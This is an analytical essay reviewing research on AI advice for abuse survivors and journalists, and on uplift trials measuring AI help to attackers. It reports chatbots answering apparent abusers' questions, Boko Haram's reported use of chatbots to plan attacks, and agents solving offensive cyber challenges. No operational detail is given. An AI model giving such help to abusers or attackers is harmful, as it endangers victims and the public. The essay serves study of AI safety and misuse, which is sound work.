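HelpBench has no count of how often advice didn't fit. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) provide one for technology-facilitated abuse in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*. They collected questions from research interviews, Reddit and Quora, and chose 193 covering 17 types of abuse, with 139 of the questions from the victim's side. They put the questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, and two chatbots made for abuse survivors, Ruth and Aimee, which are built on Claude and GPT models.

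Two researchers then rated 268 answers to the victims' questions for accuracy, completeness and safety, using about three trusted sources per question. GPT-4o answered all 139 questions, and each of the other systems answered 43 of them.

Prakash and colleagues say in their introduction that 81% of answers were ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and in their results that 86% were imperfect, which also includes answers the raters judged unsafe. The extra five points seem to be answers whose only fault was that they could endanger the survivor. Both figures reflect a strict standard, since an answer that left out one important point counted as incomplete. More worrying, the raters found 54% of GPT-4o's answers and 74% of Aimee's unsafe.

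These are some of the errors they counted:

| What the answer did | Cases | Why it didn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended a VPN against spyware, account hijacking or online harassment | 21 | A VPN does nothing about software already on the phone or an abuser who knows the password. |
| Recommended securing the home Wi-Fi | 19 | The abuser lived there, or was using spyware. |
| Recommended new passwords in response to online harassment | 16 | The abuser can harass her without getting into her accounts. |
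| Recommended new passwords for shared accounts | 11 | The abuser may control the account. |
| Didn't warn her to avoid alerting the abuser while she collects evidence | 88 | He may delete the evidence. |
| Didn't warn her that changes may provoke escalation | 80 | He may become more dangerous when he loses access. |

Prakash and colleagues list 97 inaccuracies of eight kinds. The 67 in the first four rows of the table are advice that would be sound for somebody else. The other 30 are plain mistakes, such as treating static on a phone call as a sign of spyware. This division is rough, since recommending a VPN against spyware is arguably a misunderstanding of what a VPN does. If we count the VPN cases as plain mistakes too, bad fit still accounts for 46 of the 97, nearly half.

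The study tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the February 2025 version of Claude 3.7. Both are old, and neither does the extended reasoning that is now common. Prakash and colleagues argue that many survivors probably use free versions, which tend to be weaker. But free products improve too, so 86% is not a reliable estimate of how often today's chatbots fail. Newer models' answers to HelpBench's spyware question did show the same kind of failure.

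Tabassum and colleagues found damaging guidance in 19.6% of the AI answers they checked by hand, compared with 17.3% of web pages and 13.3% of Reddit threads. They had only 250 AI answers, so the gap between AI and web pages could easily be chance. Still, these figures are no evidence that an abuse survivor is safer with a chatbot than with a search engine.

### What survivors thought of the answers

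Prakash and colleagues also asked 114 people who had experienced technology-facilitated abuse to rate how confident they would be in following the answers, and how difficult that would be. Participants were at least somewhat confident about more than 87% of the answers from Claude and Aimee, and 72% of those from Ruth. Aimee received the highest average confidence rating of the four systems, although the experts had rated it the least safe.

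Participants were no more confident in the answers that the experts considered perfect than in the others. There were only 22 perfect answers, so the study could have missed a real difference. But it suggests that survivors can't easily tell which answers are safe.

Participants noticed some problems that a fact-checker wouldn't, and they raised the fear of escalation 72 times. In one case, GPT-4o was asked how an ex who owns the family phone plan can see call details, and it suggested getting a separate plan. The advice was accurate, but the participant would have had a hard time following it because, as she pointed out, her spouse pays the bills and would want to know why she needed a separate plan.

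Participants also complained 71 times of feeling overwhelmed, and 41 of those complaints were about Ruth, which puts a standard introduction before every answer. One of Ruth's answers was 692 words long. A shorter answer with the two or three steps most important to the reader would have been easier to follow, but the model would need to know enough about the reader to choose them.

The participants rated answers to other people's questions, so the survey doesn't show how well a chatbot fits advice to the person using it.

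### When the person asking is the danger

Fitting advice to the person also means noticing when someone shouldn't get it. Of the 193 questions that Prakash and colleagues used, 54 looked as though an abuser might have written them. All four systems gave some help that an abuser could use. Ruth and Aimee, which were built to protect survivors, each answered an alarming two-thirds of the questions of this kind they were rated on, but the researchers seem to have rated each product on only six, so two-thirds probably means four answers.

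Kim and colleagues found that in 31 of their 450 real prompts, or 6.9%, the user sought help with something harmful or offensive. Nine of the 31 were aimed at a particular person, including a request for ways to gather information about a contact without their knowledge. The sample gives rare topics such as online harassment as much weight as common ones, so 6.9% isn't the share among all users. The researchers had also removed conversations that a filter flagged as toxic, which probably took out some of the worst requests.

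On a stalking forum meant for victims, Tabassum and colleagues found 2,797 questions from victims and 242 that seemed to come from abusers. They excluded the 242 from their test.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a good answer. In Kim and colleagues' test, one user wanted to hide a device containing passwords and other data in case the police raided his home. A model earns points on the checklist for declining to help him hide it and suggesting lawful ways to protect his data. So for some prompts a high quality score means that the model refused well, and averaging these scores with those for ordinary advice makes it harder to see how good the advice was.

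### Do models lack knowledge or fit?

Meiklejohn and colleagues conclude that better factual knowledge of each topic and better delivery are more likely to improve models than handling more complex questions. This counts against the claim that AI adds most by tailoring advice. If they are right, developers should teach models more about account recovery and reporting tools, and get them to write shorter answers.

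Their results give some support for this. Average scores ranged from 77% on moderation tools, such as reporting and blocking, to 88% on scams. That is a difference of 11 points, compared with 0 to 3 points for earlier steps. Many models also lost points for delivery, often because they gave more information than the user needed.

Prakash and colleagues also list omissions that a model could fix without any personal details. In 49 cases, an answer didn't mention that some spyware can survive a factory reset. In 33, it didn't explain how to restore a backup without bringing the spyware back. Anyone who asks about removing spyware needs to know these things. A model could even add the warning about escalation to every answer that mentions an abusive partner, much as NNEDV does in its guide. These additions would raise G, the score for general advice, but not the tailoring gain.

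But other omissions are harder to fix with a standard paragraph. The raters faulted 50 answers for not telling the survivor to stop using the compromised phone or account, and 46 for not telling her to keep it as evidence. She may need to do both, perhaps by using a new phone to make her plans and leaving the old one unchanged, but whether that is safe depends on what the abuser can see. An answer could include both tips and still leave her to work out whether she can follow them safely.

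Telling a model which group the user belongs to wasn't enough either. In early tests, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 often failed to consider the safety of partner abuse survivors, so Prakash and colleagues told the models that the user was a victim who wanted solutions that put her safety first. With that instruction, more than half of GPT-4o's answers were still unsafe. The study has no matching results without the instruction, so we don't know how much it helped.

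Meiklejohn and colleagues blame many of the worst answers on "a lack of context-aware safety". Their advice to concentrate on topic knowledge can still be right, since most people want to recover an account or check a suspicious email, and for them correct and readable facts probably do matter most. A survivor of abuse may need advice with fewer facts and more attention to what her abuser will notice. The everyday cases easily outweigh hers in an average over 450 questions.

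NYU's *When AI gives advice, correct is not enough*, by the same team as the abuse study, proposes that evaluators ask, "What happens if the user actually follows this advice?" HelpBench adds up points for separate criteria, so a dangerous omission can lose a model no more points than a missing detail. Judging answers by their consequences would probably make models look better on scams and worse on abuse.

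### Tests with only one message

None of these tests lets a model tailor its advice much. HelpBench's single-turn questions are all under 1,000 characters. Kim and colleagues took each prompt out of its conversation. Tabassum and colleagues used an LLM to turn long Reddit posts into short questions, which kept some details but lost most of the story.

The chatbots Ruth and Aimee sometimes began by asking the user questions from a template. To compare them fairly with the other models, Prakash and colleagues supplied possible replies in advance and told the chatbots to skip this stage. That could be one reason chatbots made for survivors did no better than general ones, since asking about a survivor's situation is one of the main things a specialised service could do better.

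The most useful evidence on conversations comes from mental health and domestic abuse support. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested six models, including the recent Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They wrote a conversation about everyday tasks, such as cooking and replying to a friend, in which the user also reveals five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. The signs come all in a single message in one version and one at a time over 21 messages in the other. Experienced support workers decided what a good response would be.

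GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met the standard in 26–59% of conversations when the signs appeared together, but in only 3–6% when the same signs were spread out. The two Claude models' rates fell much less, from 68–97% to 59–87%.

This test measured whether models notice distress and respond to it, so its percentages don't carry over to security advice. But Helen's details would also be spread across messages, with the tablet in one and the staff page in another, and a model has to combine them before it can plan around them. A model that gives good single answers may still fail to do this. GPT-5.5 gave good answers to 98% of the prompts in Kim and colleagues' test, but it is among the models that fell to 3–6% here.

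Real conversations could also go better than this, because a model could ask the user for more details, such as who set up the tablet. Peart and colleagues scripted the user's messages to keep them the same for every model, so a model couldn't get more information by asking a good question.

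## Is tailoring what people at risk most need from AI?

Research on at-risk users gives good reason to think they need advice that fits them. It is much less clear that AI can supply it safely. For someone who has nobody to ask, a correct answer in plain words may help more than a full plan.

### How at-risk users differ

Since 2015, Matthews and colleagues have studied groups such as abuse survivors, political campaign staff and people living in homeless shelters. Some of these groups have conflicting needs. A survivor whose partner checks her phone may want to delete single pages from her browsing history, because an empty history could make him suspicious. An activist facing detention may need to wipe the whole history at once. A guide that recommended clearing all history would suit the activist but could get the survivor hurt.

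The right advice also depends on how much money people have. Two-factor authentication usually protects an account, but it can lock people out of their own email if their phone is stolen or cut off over an unpaid bill, which is more likely for people in shelters. Staff on US political campaigns have little time, a small budget and often no IT staff, but they may have to keep out hackers working for foreign governments.

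The timing of advice matters as well. Most of the content creators in the research adopted protections only after a serious attack. Many had shared personal details while their audience was small, and couldn't take those details back after becoming well known.

All this supports giving at-risk users advice that fits them, but Matthews and colleagues mostly conclude that companies should make widely used products safer for everybody. Chrome, for example, lets people delete one page or their whole history without telling Google about their partner. Many at-risk users also share some needs. People living with chronic stress need easy wording and step-by-step instructions, which a product can offer without knowing anything about their lives.

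Someone still has to choose the right option, though, and Matthews and colleagues acknowledge that each extra option makes a product harder to use. A helper who knows the user's situation can make that choice easier.

### Clinics can fit advice to the person, but there are few of them

A paralegal told Havron and colleagues that safety planning is "such an individualized thing". The paralegal could think of cases where it would be better to leave spyware on the phone, and others where it should be removed immediately. So it could be right for a client to leave the researchers' New York clinic with nothing changed on her phone.

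Each consultation took two or three researchers between half an hour and two hours, or one to six hours of staff time, not counting follow-up. The team held 46 consultations in six months. *Is my phone hacked?* (Freed, Havron and colleagues, 2019), a companion study of the same clinic, raises the question of how to sustain such work.

As far as Prakash and colleagues know, the United States has only three of these clinics, in New York, Seattle and Madison, Wisconsin. They point out that the clinics can't give immediate help, and many survivors can't reach any organisation because of stigma or because the abuser controls what they do. Other helpers often lack technical knowledge. In the studies they cite, more than 85% of American domestic violence workers had worked with clients who faced technology-facilitated abuse, but Havron and colleagues report that caseworkers, lawyers and police feel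 unable to deal with the technical side. Phone shops and commercial support services often misdiagnose the problem, and can put a survivor in more danger if they fix it without planning for the abuser's reaction.

The evidence for the clinics is also limited, because Havron and colleagues counted the problems they found, which doesn't show whether clients were safer six months later. They found nothing wrong for 21 of the 44 clients, and many people were relieved to hear it. A chatbot can't honestly give that reassurance because it hasn't examined the phone.

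Scarcity is a good reason to want help from AI, but it isn't by itself a reason to want that help *tailored*. Suppose, again with made-up scores, that a survivor who lives far from any clinic would score 30 on her own (B), 60 with an AI that knows only her general question (G), and 75 with one that also knows her situation (T). Her uplift is 45 points, and the tailoring gain is 15, a third of the total. She needs fitted advice as much as anyone does, but most of her uplift comes from getting an answer at all.

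If she lived near a clinic and B were 70, the general answer would be worse than the help she already had. The AI would add only 5 points, all from tailoring. So the claim could be true for people who already have good help but false for people who have none.

### JESS, a safety chatbot for journalists

The most developed attempt to give an at-risk group tailored advice from an AI is probably JESS, short for Journalist Expert Safety Support. The Columbia Journalism Review describes its origins in *Your Job Is (More) Safe with JESS* (2026). Gina Chua, an editor at the news site Semafor, and Mike Christie, who ran safety at Reuters for a decade, came up with the idea. They built it with the ACOS Alliance, a coalition of news organisations and press freedom groups, and the Journalism Protection Initiative at the City University of New York (CUNY). The McGovern Foundation, which funds technology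 for social good, gave $550,000. JESS launched in beta in May 2026, free and only for journalists working in the United States.

JESS is designed to answer only from a closed set of documents. When a journalist asks a question, the software searches the set for relevant passages, and a language model uses them to write an answer with links to the sources. Christie created most of the documents, according to Chua's article *Safety First*, and JESS also draws on guides from groups such as Reporters Without Borders and the Freedom of the Press Foundation. Nikita Roy, who led the technical work, says the model is OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and can still make things up.

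So if JESS helps a journalist more than a public guide does, the reason may be Christie's knowledge rather than tailoring. For example, when he designed safety training at Reuters, he realised that photographers might almost dive into floodwater to save a camera they had dropped. A warning about this is useful to any photographer covering a flood, and JESS could give it without knowing anything else about her.

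JESS has two features, according to ACOS Alliance's *New AI safety tool expands critical safety guidance for journalists and editors* (2026). One gives brief answers to safety questions. The other takes journalists through a risk assessment for a coming assignment and writes a plan they can edit and take with them. Chua writes in *Safety First* that the questions in the risk assessment imitate a security adviser's, and that she hopes they will also teach journalists how to think about planning.

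JESS tailors its plans to where the journalist is going and, if she provides them, to her immigration status, race, gender and age. Kate Parkinson, a safety expert who spent at least a hundred hours testing it, told CJR that threats and hazards are universal but risk differs from person to person. She pretended to be other people to see how the advice changed. In one test she posed as a Black woman sent to cover a march in a neighbourhood where a nationalist group had been publishing her private details.

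A CJR reporter asked JESS for a plan to cover a protest in a conservative part of the country. JESS ranked its suggestions, which included head and eye protection, by priority. It described the main danger as how her identity, her outlet's logo, the crowd and the police would affect one another at that event. That is sensible, but it would apply to almost any reporter at almost any protest. JESS also began one answer with "If this is a real assignment", which might annoy a journalist frightened about a real one.

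More than a dozen journalists tested earlier versions of JESS to find gaps. One thought it could be helpful, but said its advice was sometimes overwhelming in volume or off the point. CJR reports that the answers can still run long. Martin Shelton of the Freedom of the Press Foundation called JESS helpful, but found some important digital security material out of date, which the team has since updated. Kate Ortega, operations manager at Business Insider, enjoyed using JESS and would consider adopting it alongside her own advice to reporters, but said "you need a brain" because so many bad things can happen on an assignment.

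These are impressions, and no outcome data seem to be public. We don't know whether plans made with JESS are better than plans made from a checklist, whether journalists follow them, or whether anyone has been safer as a result. At the launch, ACOS was still looking for journalists to test the plan builder. JESS's developers could learn a lot by giving similar reporters the same assignment, with some using only the question feature and others the plan builder. Safety experts could then grade the results without knowing which tool each reporter had used. The question-only group would have to ask only general questions, because JESS also answers questions about a particular situation.

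### Access, plain language and fit

Chua told CJR that you could write a big book of safety advice, but "who's going to read it?" This is a good argument for a chatbot but not for tailoring, because a chatbot that gave every reporter the same two paragraphs about floods would also be better than a book nobody reads.

JESS could succeed because of any of three benefits, which are easy to confuse. *Access* means getting sound advice at all, when it is needed. *Plain language* means understanding it. *Fit* means that the advice is right for this person's circumstances. Christie describes JESS as filling gaps, given how little safety advice journalists have, which is about access. After the 2025 announcement, Roy told the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre, that reporters take a safety course once and struggle to remember it by the time a hurricane comes. That is also about access.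 In the same interview, she said that JESS would put the information in the context of the user's own case, which is about fit.

Journalists clearly lack access to safety training. Tara Pixley surveyed 75 media professionals around the world, and reports in the Reynolds Journalism Institute's *Introducing the Journalism Source of Safety (J-SOS) app* that 41% had never had formal safety training, mostly because it was too expensive or hard to get. Pixley is building a safety app, so she has a reason to look for a gap. The format respondents most wanted was practical tools, such as checklists for a type of assignment and tip sheets on a theme. These fit the assignment or theme rather than the person, and someone could write them in advance without AI. But respondents also wanted advice that takes account of identity, which is harder to cover in a guide written for everyone.

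Survivors of sexual harm also use chatbots. *Intentional By Design* (Holden, 2026), an article for the survivor support organization Our Wave, cites a survey of 645 people, 259 of them survivors of sexual assault. At least one in four were using chatbots to help them process their experiences. This figure doesn't show whether the advice helps them.

For plain language and fit, the best evidence on what survivors want is in the comments that Prakash and colleagues collected in their survey. The survivors often praised the chatbots' answers, calling them useful 74 times. These are the main difficulties they raised, with a rough judgement of what would help:

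| Difficulty | Times raised | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Technical challenges | 92 | Plain language or fit |
| Fear of escalation | 72 | Fit |
| Too much advice | 71 | Plain language, or at least fewer words |
| Cost | 43 | Fit |
| Takes too long | 42 | Either |
| Hard to understand or follow | 36 | Plain language |
| Practical obstacles | 26 | Fit |

Fit accounts for 141 mentions and plain language for 107, but the other 134 could belong to either. Someone who struggles with a technical step may need a clearer explanation or a different step. These comments therefore show that survivors need both, but not which they need more.

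The evidence is therefore strongest for access. People who can't get to a trainer or a clinic can get an answer from a chatbot, and for everyday questions it is usually a good one. The evidence on plain language is mixed, because models write clearly but often too much. Researchers have shown fairly well that people need advice that fits their situation, but nobody has yet measured how much an AI's advice improves when it has details of that situation.

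### The risk of explaining your situation

Fit is also the only one of the three that requires the user to reveal personal details. Helen could ask how stalkers find people's addresses without saying much about herself. To get a plan that fits her situation, she has to explain what her former partner can open, where she works and which school her son attends. If he can open the conversation, he also learns what she intends to do next.

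The New York clinic took this danger seriously. Havron and colleagues didn't ask clients to sign a consent form, to avoid collecting names. They warned clients that taking printed advice home might be risky, especially if they still lived with the abuser. They also wrote a summary of each case for their own use, but noted that this could be unwise elsewhere, because the abuser's lawyers might demand it in court. Staff at the family justice centres that hosted the clinic thought that was unlikely, because the research study kept clients anonymous.

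A chatbot account often has the user's name on it. Holden warns that chatbot conversations can be discoverable in legal cases, meaning the other side may be able to obtain them. Helen would do well to ask her lawyer before typing a long account of her relationship and fears into a chatbot.

The way chatbots talk may lead people to say more than they intended. According to Holden, chatbots' affirming tone can create a false sense of safety that encourages survivors to share sensitive details. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), on women looking for sexual and reproductive health information, raises a similar concern about open-ended conversation. The possible consequences it lists depend on who sees the data, and range from partner violence and blackmail to criminal prosecution.

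Other people react by saying less. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people and chatbot advice on health and relationships, some participants found a chatbot more private than a person. Others didn't want to reveal their identity to it, including one man who otherwise liked using chatbots. This makes tailoring harder, because the details people most want to withhold may be the ones that would change the advice. A plan for covering a hostile protest could be quite different for a gay reporter, but only if he tells the AI he is gay.

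The builders of JESS have tried to limit what an adversary could find. By default, a conversation stays in the user's browser for 24 hours and not on JESS's servers, although she can choose to save it there. Roy says the chats are private and nobody uses them to train models. Keeping a chat for a day is much better than keeping it for years, but a reporter who makes her plan in the evening and crosses a border the next morning could still have it in her browser. If she uses JESS through her own Claude or ChatGPT account, the rules of those services apply, and Chua says she gets less privacy.

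The choice of model shows how hard this is even for people who care about it. In 2025, Roy told the Reuters Institute that JESS would run open-source models on CUNY's servers and avoid OpenAI's and Google's models, because journalists worried about their data. But at launch, JESS ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. There may be good reasons for the change, such as better answers, but a reporter deciding whether to mention a confidential source would want to know what OpenAI can see.

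Users can protect themselves to some extent by leaving out identifying details. Helen could write that an ex can open an account on her child's tablet, without giving names, the town or the college. The advice would be nearly as good, and a stranger who saw the conversation in a data leak would learn little. But the former partner she is hiding from would recognise himself at once, so leaving out these details would do very little to protect her from him.

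### When the advice is wrong

A generic tip that doesn't fit may be easy to dismiss. Helen can ignore a guide's advice to get a new phone because she knows she already has one. But she may be more likely to trust a wrong step in a plan written for her.

It is plausible that tailoring makes bad advice harder to spot, but there is little evidence either way. The confidence ratings that Prakash and colleagues collected suggest that survivors have trouble spotting bad advice. But nobody in the study received advice about her own situation, so the ratings don't show that tailoring adds to the problem. A direct test would put the same mistake into a generic list and a personal plan, then ask people in the situation the plan covers which steps they would follow. No such test seems to have been published.

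Links to sources, like those in JESS, help only partly with this. A journalist can click on a link to confirm that a respected guide recommends a measure, but she can't learn from the guide whether the measure suits her assignment.

An AI can also misread the person. Holden describes a tool that Sachiko Kita, a trauma researcher in Japan, built to judge from interview transcripts how far survivors had recovered. In a test on 17 transcripts, its agreement with trained interviewers was very low. It tended to read struggling survivors as hopeful if they ended on a hopeful remark. Security planning is a different task, and this was one small custom tool. But a survivor who ends a frightening message with "I'm sure it'll be fine" might get a less urgent answer for the same reason.

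### What a human helper can do

For some people, the most useful answer may be a short one that gets them to a human advocate. In *Navigating Traumatic Stress Reactions During Computer Security Interventions*, consultants from three clinics described how clients' traumatic stress made sessions harder, and the researchers used what they learned to design a new procedure for the sessions. In the survey by Prakash and colleagues, 68 survivors mentioned emotional difficulties, and one said that the stress could affect her ability to think clearly and make rational decisions. A person in the room can see that a client has stopped following and suggest a break, while a chatbot will usually wait for her next message.

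The National Domestic Violence Hotline in the United States recommends Ruth, one of the two chatbots for survivors that Prakash and colleagues tested. Prakash and colleagues ask organisations that recommend a chatbot to explain its limits as well, and they advise survivors to act on a chatbot's suggestions only if they feel safe and already have a safety plan. The advice to survivors is sound, but it is hard to follow for someone who asked a chatbot because she had nobody to help her make a plan.

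A more modest kind of tailoring might suit Helen better. The New York consultants mapped each client's devices, accounts and family members, and how they were connected, to see how an abuser might get in indirectly. A chatbot could help Helen gather the same information and list the questions she needs to ask before she sees an advocate. She and the advocate could then spend the appointment deciding what to do about the tablet and the shared account, rather than identifying them. She would still have to keep the map somewhere he can't find it.

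## Has AI planning help made harmful actors better at what they do?

AI planning help is also useful to people who mean harm, and some already use it. Former members of one armed group say chatbots made their attacks more effective. Controlled trials, in which researchers give AI to some people and withhold it from others, have mostly found small or uncertain gains. None measured whether AI makes anyone better at hiding.

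### What former Boko Haram members say

The most detailed field evidence is from northeast Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the University of Cambridge, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram and published her findings in July 2026. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the former members said the group used AI tools including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to identify captured weapons, improve explosives, plan attacks, tighten operational security and work out afterwards what had gone wrong.

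Some of these requests were for facts, such as what a captured weapon was, but others were closer to tailoring. Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* quotes a former commander as saying that when the group had an idea for an attack, it asked for tactics on "how to make it work in practice". ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* describes another case, in which fighters wanted a way past the trenches around fortified bases.

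It is much harder to tell whether the answers made a difference. One former fighter said the group once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60, and that AI helped it learn that sending 20 sometimes makes more sense. This lesson is about planning rather than a technical fact, so it is relevant to the claim, but the group might have learned it without AI, because losing 60 men would give any commander a reason to try smaller units.

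People also did much of the tailoring. Both of the group's factions set up AI units, which ASIS International says had between five and 20 people. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools, so they passed their questions up to the units, which put them to the chatbots and turned the output into advice for commanders. If that advice suited local conditions, it may have been because the people in the units knew them well.

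The interviewees' accounts of operational security have the same problem. Premium Times reports that foreign trainers linked to Islamic State gave the group laptops, VPNs and encrypted software along with the AI subscriptions. If the group became harder to monitor, the software, the trainers or the chatbots could be responsible. Juelich cautions that she can't determine whether AI measurably improved the group's capabilities, which must include its ability to hide.

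She documents former members' belief that AI made them more effective. Premium Times reviewed the 93-page report and found no platform records or forensic evidence to back up their accounts. Most of the AI use they described dates from 2024, so they were also relying on memory. One of them, quoted in Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, said of AI, "We believe it knows everything." Someone who thinks that will probably credit a chatbot with successes that had other causes.

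The interviews still deserve weight. Juelich has worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, and few researchers get former members of such a group to talk. Setting up special units and paying for several subscriptions takes effort, which suggests that commanders found the tools worth having. The interviews are good evidence that the group used AI for planning, but weaker evidence that its plans improved as a result.

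HSToday reports that Juelich doesn't claim AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. One passage of the report, quoted by ASIS International, seems to go further. It describes gains across a whole organisation, in recruitment, intelligence gathering, procurement and secure communication, that reinforce one another and together enabled operations "impossible with any single enhancement alone". Given Juelich's reported position, the passage is safer to read as a description of how gains can add up than as a finding about particular attacks.

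### Records of misuse, and who ends up in them

Chat logs can show what people actually asked, which interviews can't. AI companies hold these logs and publish some of what they find in them. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, note that researchers have now seen the first real cases of AI misuse in cyberattacks. According to DW, an expert told the British parliament that court filings also increasingly include suspects' conversations with chatbots, although security agencies often don't release the details.

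Company and court records both have gaps. A company can see that a user asked for help avoiding detection, but usually not what the user did next or whether it worked. A court may learn those things, but only about people who were caught.

Court records are a seriously biased source on whether AI helps people conceal what they do, because someone who hides successfully with AI's help never becomes a court case. The records include only people whose plans failed, whether or not the advice they got was good. A thousand such cases could show that harmful users often ask about avoiding detection, but not whether the answers help.

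Aguirre and colleagues recommend a shared database of correlations between AI misuse and malicious cyber activity. The database would be useful, particularly if it showed that attackers who use AI move faster or choose different targets. But if nobody has traced an attack to a person, there is usually no way to know which chat logs to check.

### Two tests of AI help with cyberattacks

Trials avoid some of these problems because the researchers decide who gets AI. Aguirre and colleagues ran one such trial at RAND, a research institute, for the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, some novices and some with technical skills, attempted cybersecurity challenges, half with AI and half without. The AI models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

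The challenges formed three attack chains, each running from a first step to a completed attack on a test system. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimates of AI's effect were generally not statistically significant, so chance could explain them.

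Novices gained most from AI on the opening questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to keep going, or both. This is only weak evidence against the claim that AI helps mainly by keeping a long plan coherent. If that claim were true, we might expect the advantage to grow in the later steps, but those steps were so hard that hardly anyone could have shown such an advantage.

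Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences weren't significant either. The comparison also includes only people who finished, and AI may have changed who finished. Models refused to answer at least once for half of the participants with AI, which slowed some of them down. The trial therefore tested models with working safeguards, and the same models might have helped more without them.

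The results went out of date quickly. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), the RAND team gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that can carry out commands as well as suggest them. Running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real cyber knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

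In the first study, people had eight hours to turn a chatbot's answers into actions, and most of them failed at the harder challenges. In the second, the AI chose the steps and carried them out, so the user hardly needed a plan. This suggests that putting the steps together for someone can make a very large difference. But the second study also used newer models, and Sperisen and colleagues didn't test them as ordinary chatbots, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from letting them act.

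A smaller problem is that not every success started from scratch, since one model also used progress that another model had already made on a target.

Neither RAND study tested concealment. The target systems were passive, with nobody watching for an intruder, so an attack that any defender would notice counted as much as a quiet one. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. They also point out that AI may be helping real defenders, which tests of attack alone leave out.

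Evidence from one competition suggests the opposite about skill. The security training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day contest. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reports large productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. The teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have differed in other ways. The contest is still a reason to be careful with RAND's difference between 18 and 5 points, which could be due to chance.

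### Novices in a biology laboratory

The largest public trial in biology found an even smaller difference in how many people finished. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they attempted five tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of the tasks formed the core of the process.

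The baseline was strong. The control group could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, but the researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The AI group could use the same sources, plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers assigned them to groups.

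Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the control group (6.6%). Because so few people finished, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. They calculate that, at the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

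Other measures were more favorable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. They also divided the four later tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the control group.

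Hong and colleagues' logs offer some clues about the separate effects of better facts and better combination of facts, though the researchers didn't set out to distinguish the two. Models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the control group but chose the right ones about as often. Better facts would have helped there, however well the model ordered the steps.

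In this trial, 60% of the AI group uploaded images for the models to analyse. These uploads offer a clue about tailoring, because sharing a photo of their own experiment was about the closest participants came to describing their situation to an AI. People who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. But those who were struggling may have uploaded more, which could hide a benefit.

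The trial also gives reason not to rely on users' beliefs about whether AI helps them. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource. Juelich had no comparison group against which to check interviewees' impressions.

Unlike in a real project, participants worked on separate tasks and never had to combine them into a whole from start to finish. They also worked openly in a supervised laboratory, with no reason to hide anything. A trial like this could show that AI teaches laboratory skills well without showing whether it can plan a project that nobody notices.

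### Trials in which people write a whole plan

Asking participants for a complete plan comes closer to testing the claim. In 2025, Anthropic had groups of eight to ten people spend up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies' safety practices, lists no such trial for the six other developers it covers.

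After this trial and other tests, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave dangerous uplift, so it released the model under stricter safeguards, according to the summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). The decision was a precaution and doesn't show that the plans would have worked.

Anthropic published a more detailed trial with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. PhD biologists with no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a full protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders used a 96-point rubric and checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

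| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

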